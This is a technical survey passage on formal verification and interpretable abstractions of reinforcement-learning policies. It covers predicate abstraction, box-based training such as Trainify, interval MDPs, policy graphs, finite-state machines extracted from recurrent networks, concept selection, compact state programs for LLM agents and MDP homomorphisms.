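All these methods need only a simulator, so their evidence comes from states that some agent has visited. A guarantee for every state also requires known limits on how the environment can behave and a way to compute the network's actions over whole regions of inputs.

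## Abstractions that a verifier can check for every state

Delgrange and colleagues' bounds average over the states an agent visits, so they can miss rare states. A verifier given the environment's rules and the network's weights can cover those states too. It determines whether the agent can ever move from one abstract state to another, rather than estimating how often the agent does so.

### Keeping every possible behaviour

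An abstract model over-approximates a policy if it contains every behaviour the policy can produce, and possibly others. To build one, we draw an arrow from abstract state A to abstract state B if the policy leads from at least one state in A to a state in B. We also count an abstract state as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.

Suppose an agent in the grid starts to the left of the goal's column, column 5, and must never enter the columns to the right of it. Three abstract states are enough: left of column 5, in column 5, and right of column 5. From the left, the example policy stays on the left or enters column 5. The verifier can leave out the arrow from column 5 to the right only if it proves that the network never moves right in any of the 90 states in column 5. If it does, no path of arrows leads from the start to the unsafe state. Every real run follows some path of arrows,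 so the policy is safe for every row and picture. For the same reason, the check is sound, meaning that it never passes an unsafe policy.

However, a reported violation can be false. Suppose the agent starts at (2, 3) and must never enter (5, 1). The abstract state for column 5 contains (5, 1), so in the model, the agent can reach an unsafe state. The agent actually enters the column at (5, 3) and moves up. Separating rows 1 and 2 from the other rows removes the false alarm, because the policy never moves from row 3 down to row 2.

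A coarse model can also fail to show that the agent makes progress. The arrow from the left group to itself allows a run that stays on the left forever, although the real agent leaves within four steps.

### Policy predicate abstraction

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, build such a model for a network that someone has already trained. The states consist of whole numbers within fixed limits, and the method has four steps:

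1. Choose predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about a state, such as whether x ≥ 5 or x ≤ y. States with the same answers share an abstract state, so k predicates give at most 2ᵏ abstract states.
2. Find the abstract states that contain a start state.
3. For each of them, ask a solver which other abstract states the policy can reach in one step, and draw the arrows.
4. Repeat step 3 for every newly reached abstract state until no new ones appear. If none of them contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

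In an example from Vinzent and colleagues, x and y are integers between 0 and 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and an action lowers x by 1. To check whether this action can lead from the abstract state where the predicate is true to the one where it is false, the solver searches for values with x ≥ y and x − 1 < y, and finds x = y = 1. To include the policy in the query, Vinzent and colleagues add a constraint for every neuron and require the network's output for this action to exceed its outputs for all the others. The action makes the predicate false only when x = y, so the transition disappears if the network picks another action in all such states.

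These queries are hard because each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of these cases, and a general-purpose solver rarely finished. Vinzent and colleagues therefore start by letting the state variables take fractional values, so that they can use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If this relaxed query has no solution, there is no arrow. If Marabou returns a fractional value such as x = 2.5, they repeat the query once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3, and continue in this way until they find a whole-number solution or show that none exists.

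Vinzent and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons on four kinds of planning problem, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. They describe the problems in detail in a technical report.

- In Racetrack, a car on a small map must not crash into a wall. The method proved nothing about the 1,000 start states until the predicates distinguished every value of every variable, at which point the abstraction no longer merged anything.
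- In Blocksworld, the agent restacks six or eight blocks and must not put too many on the table. The method proved all start states safe (202 and 4,139 of them) once the predicates captured everything except the cost counters for failed moves.
- In a sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles, one tile must stay out of a certain position. The method proved 4,839 of 4,900 start states safe. The other 61 may be unsafe or may be false alarms.
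- In Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge with more than one of its 15 packages. A separate search found that the two smaller networks can break this rule in a single step.

That search chains together one copy of the network for each time step. It is good at finding short violations, but outside Racetrack it never got past seven steps. Listing every reachable state took less than a second for each Racetrack network and ran out of memory on all the other problems. Predicate abstraction was sometimes faster with the policy fixed than in its classical version, which allows any action, because a fixed policy reaches only part of the state space.

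The proofs apply to the models, whose simplifications affect what counts as safe. The Racetrack model checks for walls only where each move ends, so a car that passes through a wall mid-move doesn't count as having crashed. A run also stops if the network picks an unavailable action, so a policy that gets stuck counts as safe. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) adds that the method needs the network's weights, a formal model of the task, and predicates supplied by hand.

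In an earlier paper with the same title, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) suggest that the graph could also serve as an explanation. A user would see a small summary of the policy's behaviour and could refine the abstraction to see more detail. They left this idea for future work, but it is attractive because the state map is only a list of inequalities and the graph includes everything the policy can do. However, when an abstract state has arrows for several actions, the user can't tell from the graph which one the network will take.

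### Refining the abstraction automatically

Counterexample-guided refinement is the standard way to avoid choosing predicates by hand. A program starts with a coarse abstraction and checks it. If the checker reports a violation, the program tests whether the violation can really happen. If it can't, the program splits the abstract states that caused the false alarm and checks again.

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) applies the same loop to the network itself. Merging neurons gives a smaller network that over-approximates the original, and a false counterexample means that too many neurons were merged. For policies, Vinzent and colleagues name automatic refinement as the next step. They expect that refinement will have to be extended, because new predicates would have to separate states in which the network behaves differently.

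### Training on abstract states

Another option is to fix the abstraction before training. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) points out that a network trained on a finite number of abstract states is essentially a finite function from abstract states to actions. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) combines this idea with refinement.

Trainify divides the range of each measured quantity into intervals, so each abstract state is a box. The network takes the edges of the box as input, two numbers for each quantity, instead of the exact state. All states in a box therefore get the same action. This design makes the network checkable, because a verifier can find that action by running the network once, without analyzing its weights.

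To find the successors of a box, Trainify computes how far the environment can carry the states in it. In Mountain Car, take the box with position p between 0 and 0.2 and velocity v between 0 and 0.02, and suppose that the network's action is 0.001. The next position is p + v, which lies between 0 and 0.22. The next velocity is

v + 0.001 − 0.0025 · cos(3p),

which lies between −0.0015 and about 0.0189. (Jin and colleagues print −0.0035 and 0.0165, which don't follow from this formula.) Trainify draws an arrow to every box that overlaps this region.

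A model checker then tests the required properties. If one fails, Trainify splits the boxes where it fails, retrains the network and checks again. Trainify doesn't test whether the violation is real, because the exact starting state of the run can't be determined from a box. It splits boxes only along the quantities that the property mentions. In a task with 20 quantities, halving a box along all of them would produce about a million boxes.

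Jin and colleagues tested six control tasks, including three standard nonlinear systems known as B1, B2 and Tora. The table gives their results for the largest network in each task. The last column is the average time for one round of checking.

| Task | Property | Return, Trainify | Return, ordinary training | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | reaches the hilltop | −110 | −111 | 29 |
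| Pendulum | stays within 90° of upright | −131 | −133 | 1.2 |
| CartPole | keeps the pole up for a set time | 500 | 500 | 3,266 |
| B1 | reaches the target | −117 | −118 | 66 |
| B2 | reaches the target | −27 | −24 | 1.3 |
| Tora | stays within limits for a set time | 50 | 50 | 1,242 |

Training on boxes barely reduced reward, and all 16 combinations of network and property passed verification. Jin and colleagues used a tool called Verisig 2.0 to check networks trained in the ordinary way. It verified eight of the 16 combinations, reached no conclusion on two, and could not check the other six because it didn't support the property. Simulations showed violations in three of the eight unverified combinations.

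The size of the network hardly affects how long Trainify's checks take. When the Mountain Car network grew from 16 to 200 neurons per layer, the time to check that the car reaches the hilltop rose from 27 to 29 seconds, while Verisig's time for the ordinary network rose from 46 to 3,709 seconds.

The proofs depend on the computed regions being large enough. Jin and colleagues compute them with SciPy, a general numerical library. If its optimiser stopped at a local maximum, the region would be too small, and the model could lack a transition that the real system makes.

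### One linear rule for each box

If the best action changes gradually with the state, a policy with one fixed action per box needs many boxes. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, reduce the number by giving each box a linear rule instead. Their network again receives only the edges of the box, but it outputs the coefficients b, c₁, …, cₙ of the rule

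a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the exact measurements and a is the action.

In their example, a system with two quantities has four boxes. For the box in which both quantities are negative, the trained network gives

a = −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂,

and its coefficients for the other three boxes are similar. Twelve numbers therefore describe the policy exactly, and a person can summarise them as "push against both quantities with a strength of a little under 2". Few policies in this literature have such a short and complete description.

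Tian and colleagues prove that a model containing these rules has exactly the same runs as the system with the network, so the verifier only has to over-approximate how the environment changes between decisions. Tools for ordinary networks over-approximate the network as well, and the combined error can grow at every step until the result is useless.

For each task, Tian and colleagues increased the number of boxes until the policy reached a preset reward. They report learning curves comparable to those of ordinary networks. The table compares fixed actions with linear rules and gives the number of coefficients in the linear policy, which follows from the number of boxes.

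| Task | Measured quantities | Boxes, fixed actions | Boxes, linear rules | Coefficients, linear rules | Verification time, linear rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.1 to 2.6 s |
| B2 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 12 | about 0.6 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 254 | 16 | 80 | 151 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 412 | 1 | 39 | 1,054 s |

The method verified all 26 cases, which covered eight tasks and several network sizes. For ordinary networks, the tools Polar and Verisig 2.0 verified 20 and nine cases respectively. In the most extreme comparison, the new method took 3.3 seconds and Verisig took 1,443 seconds. On the quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, both older tools ran out of time after two steps, while the new method covered 15 steps.

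The quadrotor policy uses a single box, so the network always receives the same edges and outputs the same coefficients. The whole policy is therefore one linear rule for each of three controls, and the network, with three layers of 64 neurons, served only to find the rules' 39 coefficients. The check is feasible because this flight task has a very simple solution, and it covers only 15 steps from a given set of starting states.

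Like distillation, Trainify and the piecewise-linear method produce a new policy and don't explain an existing network.

### Policies that randomise

For a policy that chooses actions at random, a verifier needs to know how likely each move is as well as which moves are possible, because an unsafe move may have a probability of one in a million or one in two. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses interval MDPs, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. The ranges are needed because the network gives different probabilities in different states that belong to the same abstract state. The children's board game with a slightly loaded die was also an interval MDP, but its ranges described uncertainty about the die.

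For each abstract state, a solver bounds the score the network can give each action. An action is most likely when its score is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible, so bounds on the scores give bounds on the probabilities. If any probability range is too wide, the program splits the abstract state. It uses 1,000 sampled states to choose where to split, but the solver checks that the resulting ranges are narrow enough. A model checker then finds the highest probability of failure within k steps that the ranges allow. Bacci and Parker prove that the real probability can't be higher.

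Wide ranges make this bound very pessimistic. Suppose a policy makes a fatal move with probability between 0.1 and 0.3 at each step. The real chance of failure within seven steps could be as low as 1 − 0.9⁷, or 0.52, but the bound is 1 − 0.7⁷, or 0.92.

The experiments show the same effect. In a task where a car must not hit the one ahead, the coarsest settings gave 3,776 abstract states and a bound of 0.62 on the failure probability after 29 minutes, while the finest gave 16,899 abstract states and a bound of 0.031 after 152 minutes. The first bound was therefore high because the abstraction was coarse, not because the policy was dangerous. For a paddle keeping a ball bouncing from a small range of starting states, 411 abstract states were enough to prove a failure probability of 0 over 20 steps. For balancing a pendulum, a bound of 0.057 took 14,726 abstract states and 71 minutes.

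These guarantees cover short periods. With a three-hour time limit, Bacci and Parker could usually check no more than 20 steps for the ball, seven for the car and six for the pendulum.

### The position in 2026

Most current tools check single decisions. In Marzari and colleagues' comparison, only three methods cover several steps, and two of those give only probabilistic guarantees. The third relies on certificates from control theory, which are functions whose values show that the system can't leave a safe region. If the certificate is itself a learned network, it must be verified too.

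To prove properties of whole trajectories, these methods require the environment's dynamics or conservative bounds on them. Over-approximation errors also tend to grow with the number of steps. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, so it is hard to tell which methods perform best. They describe policies with memory as an open problem, because the number of abstract states can grow exponentially with the size of the memory or the number of steps. Transformers are another open problem, since most verifiers assume piecewise-linear networks.

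Someone without a usable model of the environment can still search for failures in simulation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this falsification and lists it among the methods with weaker guarantees.

Even with a perfect model of the environment, there can be too many boxes to check. If we cut each quantity into ten intervals, a task with 4 quantities has 10⁴ boxes and a task with 20 has 10²⁰. At a million runs per second, running the network once on every box would take a hundredth of a second for the first task and about three million years for the second.

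This count assumes a uniform division, and a particular policy may need far fewer boxes. Ten intervals for each of the quadrotor's 12 quantities would give 10¹² boxes, but Tian and colleagues needed 412 boxes with fixed actions and one with linear rules. A verifier can also skip boxes that the agent never reaches, and in a symmetric task one check may cover a state and its mirror images.

If a policy takes images as input, splitting each pixel's range into just two intervals gives as many boxes as there are black-and-white images of that size, which is far too many to check. The policies that Vinzent, Jin, Tian, Bacci and their colleagues verified all take a few measured quantities, such as positions and speeds, instead of images. A robot with a camera would also need a network to estimate those quantities, and the proof wouldn't cover that network.

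## Policy graphs, state machines and state maps that people can read

Bacci and Parker's most fine-grained model of the car had too many abstract states for a person to read. A person needs a graph that fits on a page and a way to tell which node the agent is in.

### Abstracted policy graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, draw such graphs for policies that are already trained. Each node is a group of states in which the policy takes the same action. The probability on each arrow is the share of recorded steps from the first group that ended in the second. Predicate abstraction draws an arrow whenever the move is possible from at least one state, but these graphs leave out possible moves that never occurred in the recordings, so they can't prove that the agent never does something.

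The method needs recorded steps, the policy's value function, and a list of yes-or-no features that describe each state:

1. Group the recorded states by the action that the policy takes in them.
2. Compute how important each feature is within each group.
3. Find the group with the most important feature and split it on that feature.
4. Repeat until no importance exceeds a threshold, then count the moves between groups.

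The importance of a feature in a group is the size of

(q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states in which the answer is no and yes, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. Topin and Veloso use value as a cheap substitute for future behaviour, since comparing all future actions directly would take too much computation.

The substitute is imperfect. If we group the grid's cells by action and exact value, we get 25 nodes. Cell (2, 3) shares its node with seven other cells that are five moves from the goal and from which the policy goes right. Two of the eight are next to the goal's column, so the graph gives a 1/4 chance that the agent turns up or down after one step, although an agent at (2, 3) never does. Averages can also hide differences. If a group's states have two binary features, all four combinations are equally common, and the value is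 10 when the features match and 0 when they don't, then both features have importance 0 and the method never splits the group.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated workshop, where an agent makes items out of other items until it has made item 1. A state lists which items are in stock. In one graph for eight items, a node contains every state with items 2 and 3 in stock, and the action there is to make item 1. The workshops had 5 to 30 items, and therefore 32 to about a billion states, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. They think the size of the graph depends mainly on how many steps the task takes.

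In workshops without randomness, the graphs predicted future actions correctly. When chance determined which ingredients the agent used up, predictions became steadily less accurate for actions further in the future.

The node for items 2 and 3 has a simple membership rule, but other nodes may not. The first split is by action, so finding a state's node can require running the network to see what the policy does there. The five-state explanation of the grid had the same flaw.

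Another way to improve a graph is to change the policy. *ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, builds on the observation that policy graphs with larger clusters of states have higher fidelity. It first trains the network on abstract states, an approach that Zhang recommends for verification in *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* and that Trainify also uses. It then clusters the abstract states so that all states in a cluster lead to the same action. The largest gain in fidelity over the best earlier method was 26.63%, and rewards stayed competitive. In a user study, people's predictions of the agent became 35.7% more accurate on average. These results apply to networks that ATA trained to be easy to describe.

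High fidelity can also be trivial. *ReShap* (2026) measures how often simple rules agree with policies for Atari games. In two of the games, one of the trained policies took the same action throughout the recorded runs, so the rule "always take this action" would have 100% fidelity.

### State machines from networks with memory

These graphs assume that the action depends only on the current state. A recurrent network also has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert such a network into a Moore machine. This is a finite set of memory states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next memory state for each observation symbol. The conversion has five steps:

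1. Run the trained network and store its memory vectors and the features it computes from each image.
2. Train two autoencoders, one for memory and one for features. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here, every number in the compressed version must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the network, so that it can use only what survives the compression. If its behaviour changes, train it further to match the original's action probabilities.
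4. Run the new network, list the distinct codes that occur, and enter the observed transitions in the table.
5. Merge memory states and observation symbols wherever the table allows it.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on small tasks for which they knew the right machine, and usually recovered it exactly. When they didn't, the results showed that a few errors can make the extracted machine much larger. For one simple language, the smallest machine has four states, but an extracted machine with 96% accuracy had 115 states.

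They then extracted machines for six Atari games. The table shows the best-scoring machine for each game, or the smallest one if several tied.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Memory states before merging | Memory states after merging | Observation symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
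| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

Some of these machines are informative. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions followed by a loop, which is not obvious from watching it play. The Breakout machine lost points because it never presses the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, a situation that rarely comes up.

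The Pong machine has one memory state for each action, and each observation symbol leads to the same memory state whatever came before. The machine is therefore a lookup table from ten symbols to three actions. Almost all the processing is in assigning each frame to a symbol, which is done by an image network with an autoencoder.

### When the smallest machine misleads

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021), Koul and Fern criticise the last step of their earlier method, minimising the machine, because it can merge states that mean different things. In Pong, for example, frames that look quite different to a person all led into the same memory state.

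Much of the trouble probably comes from gaps in the table. One of their Pong machines has 383 memory states and 369 observation symbols, so its table has 141,327 entries. Nearly all are blank because those combinations of state and observation never occurred. The standard merging algorithm is meant for incomplete tables and can fill the blanks with whatever values allow a merge, so it can merge two unrelated states as long as their recorded entries don't conflict.

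Danesh and colleagues instead start from the unmerged machine and simplify only the drawing. They replace each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow, unroll loops that the agent passes through once, and combine parallel arrows. This leaves the decision points, which are the states where the next step depends on the observation.

They then test whether each decision matters. A program removes one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the agent down the most common branch instead. If the score holds up, the branch stays out. The table gives their results for the smaller of two autoencoder sizes.

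| Task | Memory states | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States in smallest machine | Decision points in smallest machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
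| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 | 41 |

The clearest case is Boxing, where the unmerged machine has no decision points, so the policy plays a fixed sequence of moves. In the smallest machine, all 19 states are decision points, and a reader would mistakenly conclude that the agent constantly reacts to its opponent. In effect, the small machine uses the screen to keep track of its place in the sequence.

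In another Pong machine, one decision point remained after the simplifications, and the agent reached it once per round. The branch it took depended on the ball's starting position, which differs slightly between even and odd rounds. Removing the extra branches left the score at 21. All seven Atari policies kept their scores with every branch removed. These versions of the games had no randomness, so a fixed sequence of actions could succeed. When Danesh and colleagues tried games with randomness, different episodes mostly produced different memory states, and the machines were hard to analyse.

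The control tasks start from random positions, so a fixed sequence of actions isn't enough. For CartPole, pruning left four states with an intuitive rule: push left until the pole's velocity crosses a threshold, then push right. For Lunar Lander, pruning kept 184 of the 195 decision points, and Danesh and colleagues could not describe the machine concisely.

Pruning keeps the score but changes the policy. The original Pong agent plays even and odd rounds differently, so predicting its next move requires the branch that pruning removed.

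### What people can do with a policy graph

In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-experts can use such graphs. Their method, CAPS, labels each node with user-supplied phrases, such as "High up on the left slope" and "Moving left slowly". The task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

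The participants were 163 online workers. Each saw one picture of the car, with either one of three kinds of graph or no graph. Those with a graph first had to say which node the car was in. Then they learned the correct node and had to predict the agent's next action.

| Graph | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Nodes without labels (Topin and Veloso's method) | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
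| Nodes with pictures (another earlier method) | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| Nodes with phrases (CAPS) | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

(The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, which doesn't match these results.)

The car has only three actions, so random guesses would be right about a third of the time. People without a graph did far worse, presumably because the agent's best move is often the opposite of what people expect. Liu and colleagues chose the three pictures by hand, so the percentages may not hold for other moments in the task.

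People had more trouble finding the node than predicting the action. Of the 36 people who found the node in the CAPS graph, 32 also predicted the action, while only one person found it in the graph without labels. The study is therefore mainly evidence that people need a state map in words. The words are approximate, because CAPS includes a phrase if it is true of more than a set share of a node's states, even if it is false of the rest.

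Liu and colleagues also let students ask "what if" questions about an agent, and recorded how confident they felt. In a simple grid task, 31 of the 51 students started at the highest confidence level, but only 55% of those 31 correctly said how many steps the agent would take, compared with all nine who started at the second-lowest level.

Participants' ratings of explanations can be just as unreliable. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new summary of a team of agents with a set of policy graphs, one for each agent, and each participant used both. Participants answered questions about coordination better with the summary, because with the graphs they had to work out how the agents cooperated by comparing one graph with another. But they rated the two formats about equally.

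Some studies test an easier skill. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree that imitates a Ms. Pac-Man policy, and asked which action the tree would choose in various states. A correct answer shows that someone can follow the tree, but the network may choose a different action. The questions in the human study of *ReShap* describe states with values such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615", and people can follow the branches of such a tree without knowing what the features mean.

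### A state map made of concepts

A readable graph explains little if a large network decides which node an input belongs to. One remedy is to build the map from concepts, which are yes-or-no questions a person can answer, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle. A concept predictor computes the answers from the image, and the policy chooses its action from the answers alone.

People usually choose the concepts by hand. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate the choice in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat concepts as a state abstraction that merges all states with the same concept values, and measure its error ε as the largest difference in any action's value between two merged states. A bound from Abel and colleagues implies that the best policy using only these concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value.

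This criterion can be stricter than a policy needs. In the grid, four concepts are enough for the example policy: whether the agent is left of the goal, right of it, below it or above it. They produce nine abstract states, and the policy takes a single action in each. But (1, 1) and (4, 4) fall in the same abstract state, although one is eight moves from the goal and the other is two. With γ = 0.9, ε is about 3.8 and the bound is about 760, although no value in the task exceeds 10.

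The selection algorithm therefore merges states with similar action values where it can, while trying to separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the original policy acts differently. Up to a quarter of those pairs may still share all their answers, so the new policy is not guaranteed to reproduce the original. Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version finds the concepts with the smallest ε, but in their experiments they drop a constraint that the proof needs, because performance was better without it.

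They tested the algorithm on five tasks, allowing it a quarter of the available concepts, such as 3 of 12 in CartPole and 57 of 228 in Pong. When the policy received perfect answers, the algorithm beat three simpler selection rules in four tasks, by margins from 5% in Boxing to 159% in CartPole, but it did poorly in Pong.

When the input is images, the concept predictors are themselves convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Most are at least 95% accurate, but those for velocities in CartPole reach only about 85%. If 57 predictors were each 95% accurate and made independent errors, all would be right in only about 5% of frames. Raman and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, errors in a single state can merge the two states whose action values differ most.

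The policy also receives the predictors' raw scores instead of yes-or-no answers, so it can react to differences that the concept names don't capture. The concepts make the connection between the predictor network and the policy network readable, but they don't explain what happens inside either one.

That connection is still useful because a person can test each predictor separately and correct its wrong predictions while the agent runs. In CartPole, correcting half of the selected concepts raised the reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. Reading the whole policy as a table would be harder, since the 228 concepts in Pong occurred in 1,951 different combinations over 200,000 steps.

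### A state map written as a program

An agent built on a language model usually chooses each action by rereading everything that has happened so far. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace this history with a short state that an ordinary Python program φ maintains:

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}).

At each step, the program combines the previous state, the newest observation and the last action into a new state, and discards the rest of the history. The language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, stays the same and receives only the new state.

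The same model also writes the programs. The search starts with a program that collects everything. In each round, the model alters one program or combines two, and the agent tries the result on training tasks. If the agent fails too often, the model compares these runs with runs that used the full history, looks for missing information and repairs the program. A program is acceptable if the agent's success rate is at least 90% of its rate with the full history and the agent's input is shorter than with the starting program. Among acceptable programs, the search favours those with higher success and shorter input.

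Chittepu and colleagues tested ten families of tasks in two text simulators. Six are household chores in ALFWorld, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, sometimes after cleaning, heating or cooling it. The other four are ScienceWorld tasks on lifespans, forces, classification and genetics. The model's average input per step fell by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld.

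Over three runs on 254 new task instances, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the programs and 80.2% with the full history. The 95% confidence interval for this 1.7-point difference runs from −1.8 to 5.3, so the programs could be slightly worse than the full history. With only the most recent steps, in about the same amount of text, the agent's success rate was 10 points lower than with the programs.

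The program for placing one object has 278 lines and up to 11 fields, including the current location, the places already searched and the object in hand. The longest program has 428 lines. The two shortest, at 10 and 18 lines, just keep the last 40 steps and save almost no input, so ranking these explanations by program length alone would put the least informative ones first. Many of the longer programs search for stock phrases such as "you arrive at", so a simulator with different wording could break them.

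Chittepu and colleagues tested which fields matter by hiding them from the model one group at a time. When they hid the record of which objects were already clean, success in the cleaning task fell from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until time ran out. This record had never appeared in the model's written reasoning. In the household tasks, the goal fields appeared in that reasoning more often than any others, but hiding them made no measurable difference, since the goal was already in the instructions.

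### Preserving success without preserving behaviour

The search requires only that success doesn't fall too far. Chittepu and colleagues compare this with two stricter requirements. Let J_full be the success rate with the full history, and J_φ the rate with the program. Let B measure the difference in behaviour: at each step, take the total variation distance between the model's action probabilities given the full history and given the short state, then add up the averages over the episode. They prove that

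J_full − J_φ ≤ |J_full − J_φ| ≤ B.

If B is small, the success rates must be close, but equal success rates do not limit B. In the grid, the horizontal-first and vertical-first policies both always succeed from (2, 3), but B is 3 because they choose different actions at (2, 3), (3, 3) and (4, 3) along the horizontal-first route.

Chittepu and colleagues deliberately chose the weakest requirement. Their tasks have many solutions, and matching behaviour is hard to achieve with a model that they can use but not inspect. The search instructions forbid advice to copy the original agent's sequence of actions. A weaker requirement admits more programs, so the smallest acceptable state may be smaller but cannot be larger. The 71% cut is therefore evidence of how little information the model needs to succeed about as often as it does with the full history, not of how little would determine its actions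 with that history. If the original agent opened a particular cupboard for no good reason, the program need not contain whatever prompted it.

Even for the new agent, the program explains only the state map. The language model still turns the text of each state into an action, and no rule or table describes how. For example, the experiment showed that the model needs the hidden cleaning record to stop cleaning, but not which internal computation uses the record or what other entries might make the model stop. A model checker couldn't help, because the programs don't come with a finite list of states or a table of transitions.

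The programs may also describe the tasks more than the model. Chittepu and colleagues gave the ALFWorld programs, unchanged, to a different model, Qwen-3.5-397B. Its success rate was 1.5 points lower than with the full history (interval −5.9 to 2.5). If two models can work from the same fields, the fields probably record what the tasks require, and each model could still use them in its own way.

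## Symmetry: MDP homomorphisms and equivariant networks

An MDP homomorphism can rename actions when it merges states, which bisimulation can't do. In the grid, bisimulation can't merge cell (2, 3) with its mirror image (8, 3), because the agent has to move right from one and left from the other. A person would cover both cells with the instruction "go towards the goal's column", where "towards" means right in the first cell and left in the second.

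### Merging states and renaming actions

Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended Dean and Givan's minimisation method to include symmetries. An MDP homomorphism maps an MDP onto a smaller one. It consists of a state map φ and, for each state s, an action map α_s that turns real actions into abstract ones. For all states s and s′ and every action a, it must satisfy

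R̄(φ(s), α_s(a)) = R(s, a) and

T̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), α_s(a)) = Σ T(s″ | s, a), summed over all s″ with φ(s″) = φ(s′).

The first condition preserves rewards. The second makes the abstract model's probability of reaching an abstract state equal to the total probability, in the original MDP, of reaching the states that φ maps to it. If the action maps leave every action unchanged, these are the conditions for bisimulation. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, point out that bisimulation can't represent symmetries because it requires actions to match exactly.

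The grid has eight symmetries: leaving it as it is, three rotations, and reflections across the middle column, the middle row and the two diagonals. They form a group, so undoing one or combining two gives one of the eight. A cell's orbit is the set of cells that these symmetries can move it to. The goal is alone in its orbit. The other cells in the middle row, the middle column and the diagonals form eight orbits of four cells each, and the remaining 48 cells form six orbits of eight. The 81 positions therefore reduce to 15 orbits.

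To find a cell's orbit, we write down its horizontal and vertical distances from the goal with the larger one first. Both (2, 3) and (3, 2) give the pair 3, 2. Moving right from (2, 3) and moving up from (3, 2) both reduce the larger distance. The state map and the action maps therefore fit in a few lines of code, whereas few of the learned encoders in this field could be written that briefly.

A homomorphism doesn't have to come from a group of symmetries. No rotation or reflection maps (2, 3) to (1, 4), but both cells are five moves from the goal, and from each the agent can move closer or farther away. If we rename the actions "closer", "farther" and "stay", nine abstract states are enough for the whole grid, one for each distance from 0 to 8. (The goal and the corners offer only two of the three actions.) Bisimulation needs 81 states to preserve the same rewards and transitions.

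### Lifting a policy back

To use a policy π̄ that someone has found for the smaller model, we have to translate its abstract actions back into real ones. This step is called lifting. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, use the rule

π(a | s) = π̄(ā | φ(s)) / (number of actions that α_s sends to ā), where ā = α_s(a).

If π̄ chooses "closer" in the nine-state model, the lifted policy at (2, 3) moves right or up with probability 1/2 each. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues prove that any other split of the probability between these two moves leaves the value of every state unchanged. An optimal abstract policy lifts to an optimal policy for the original task.

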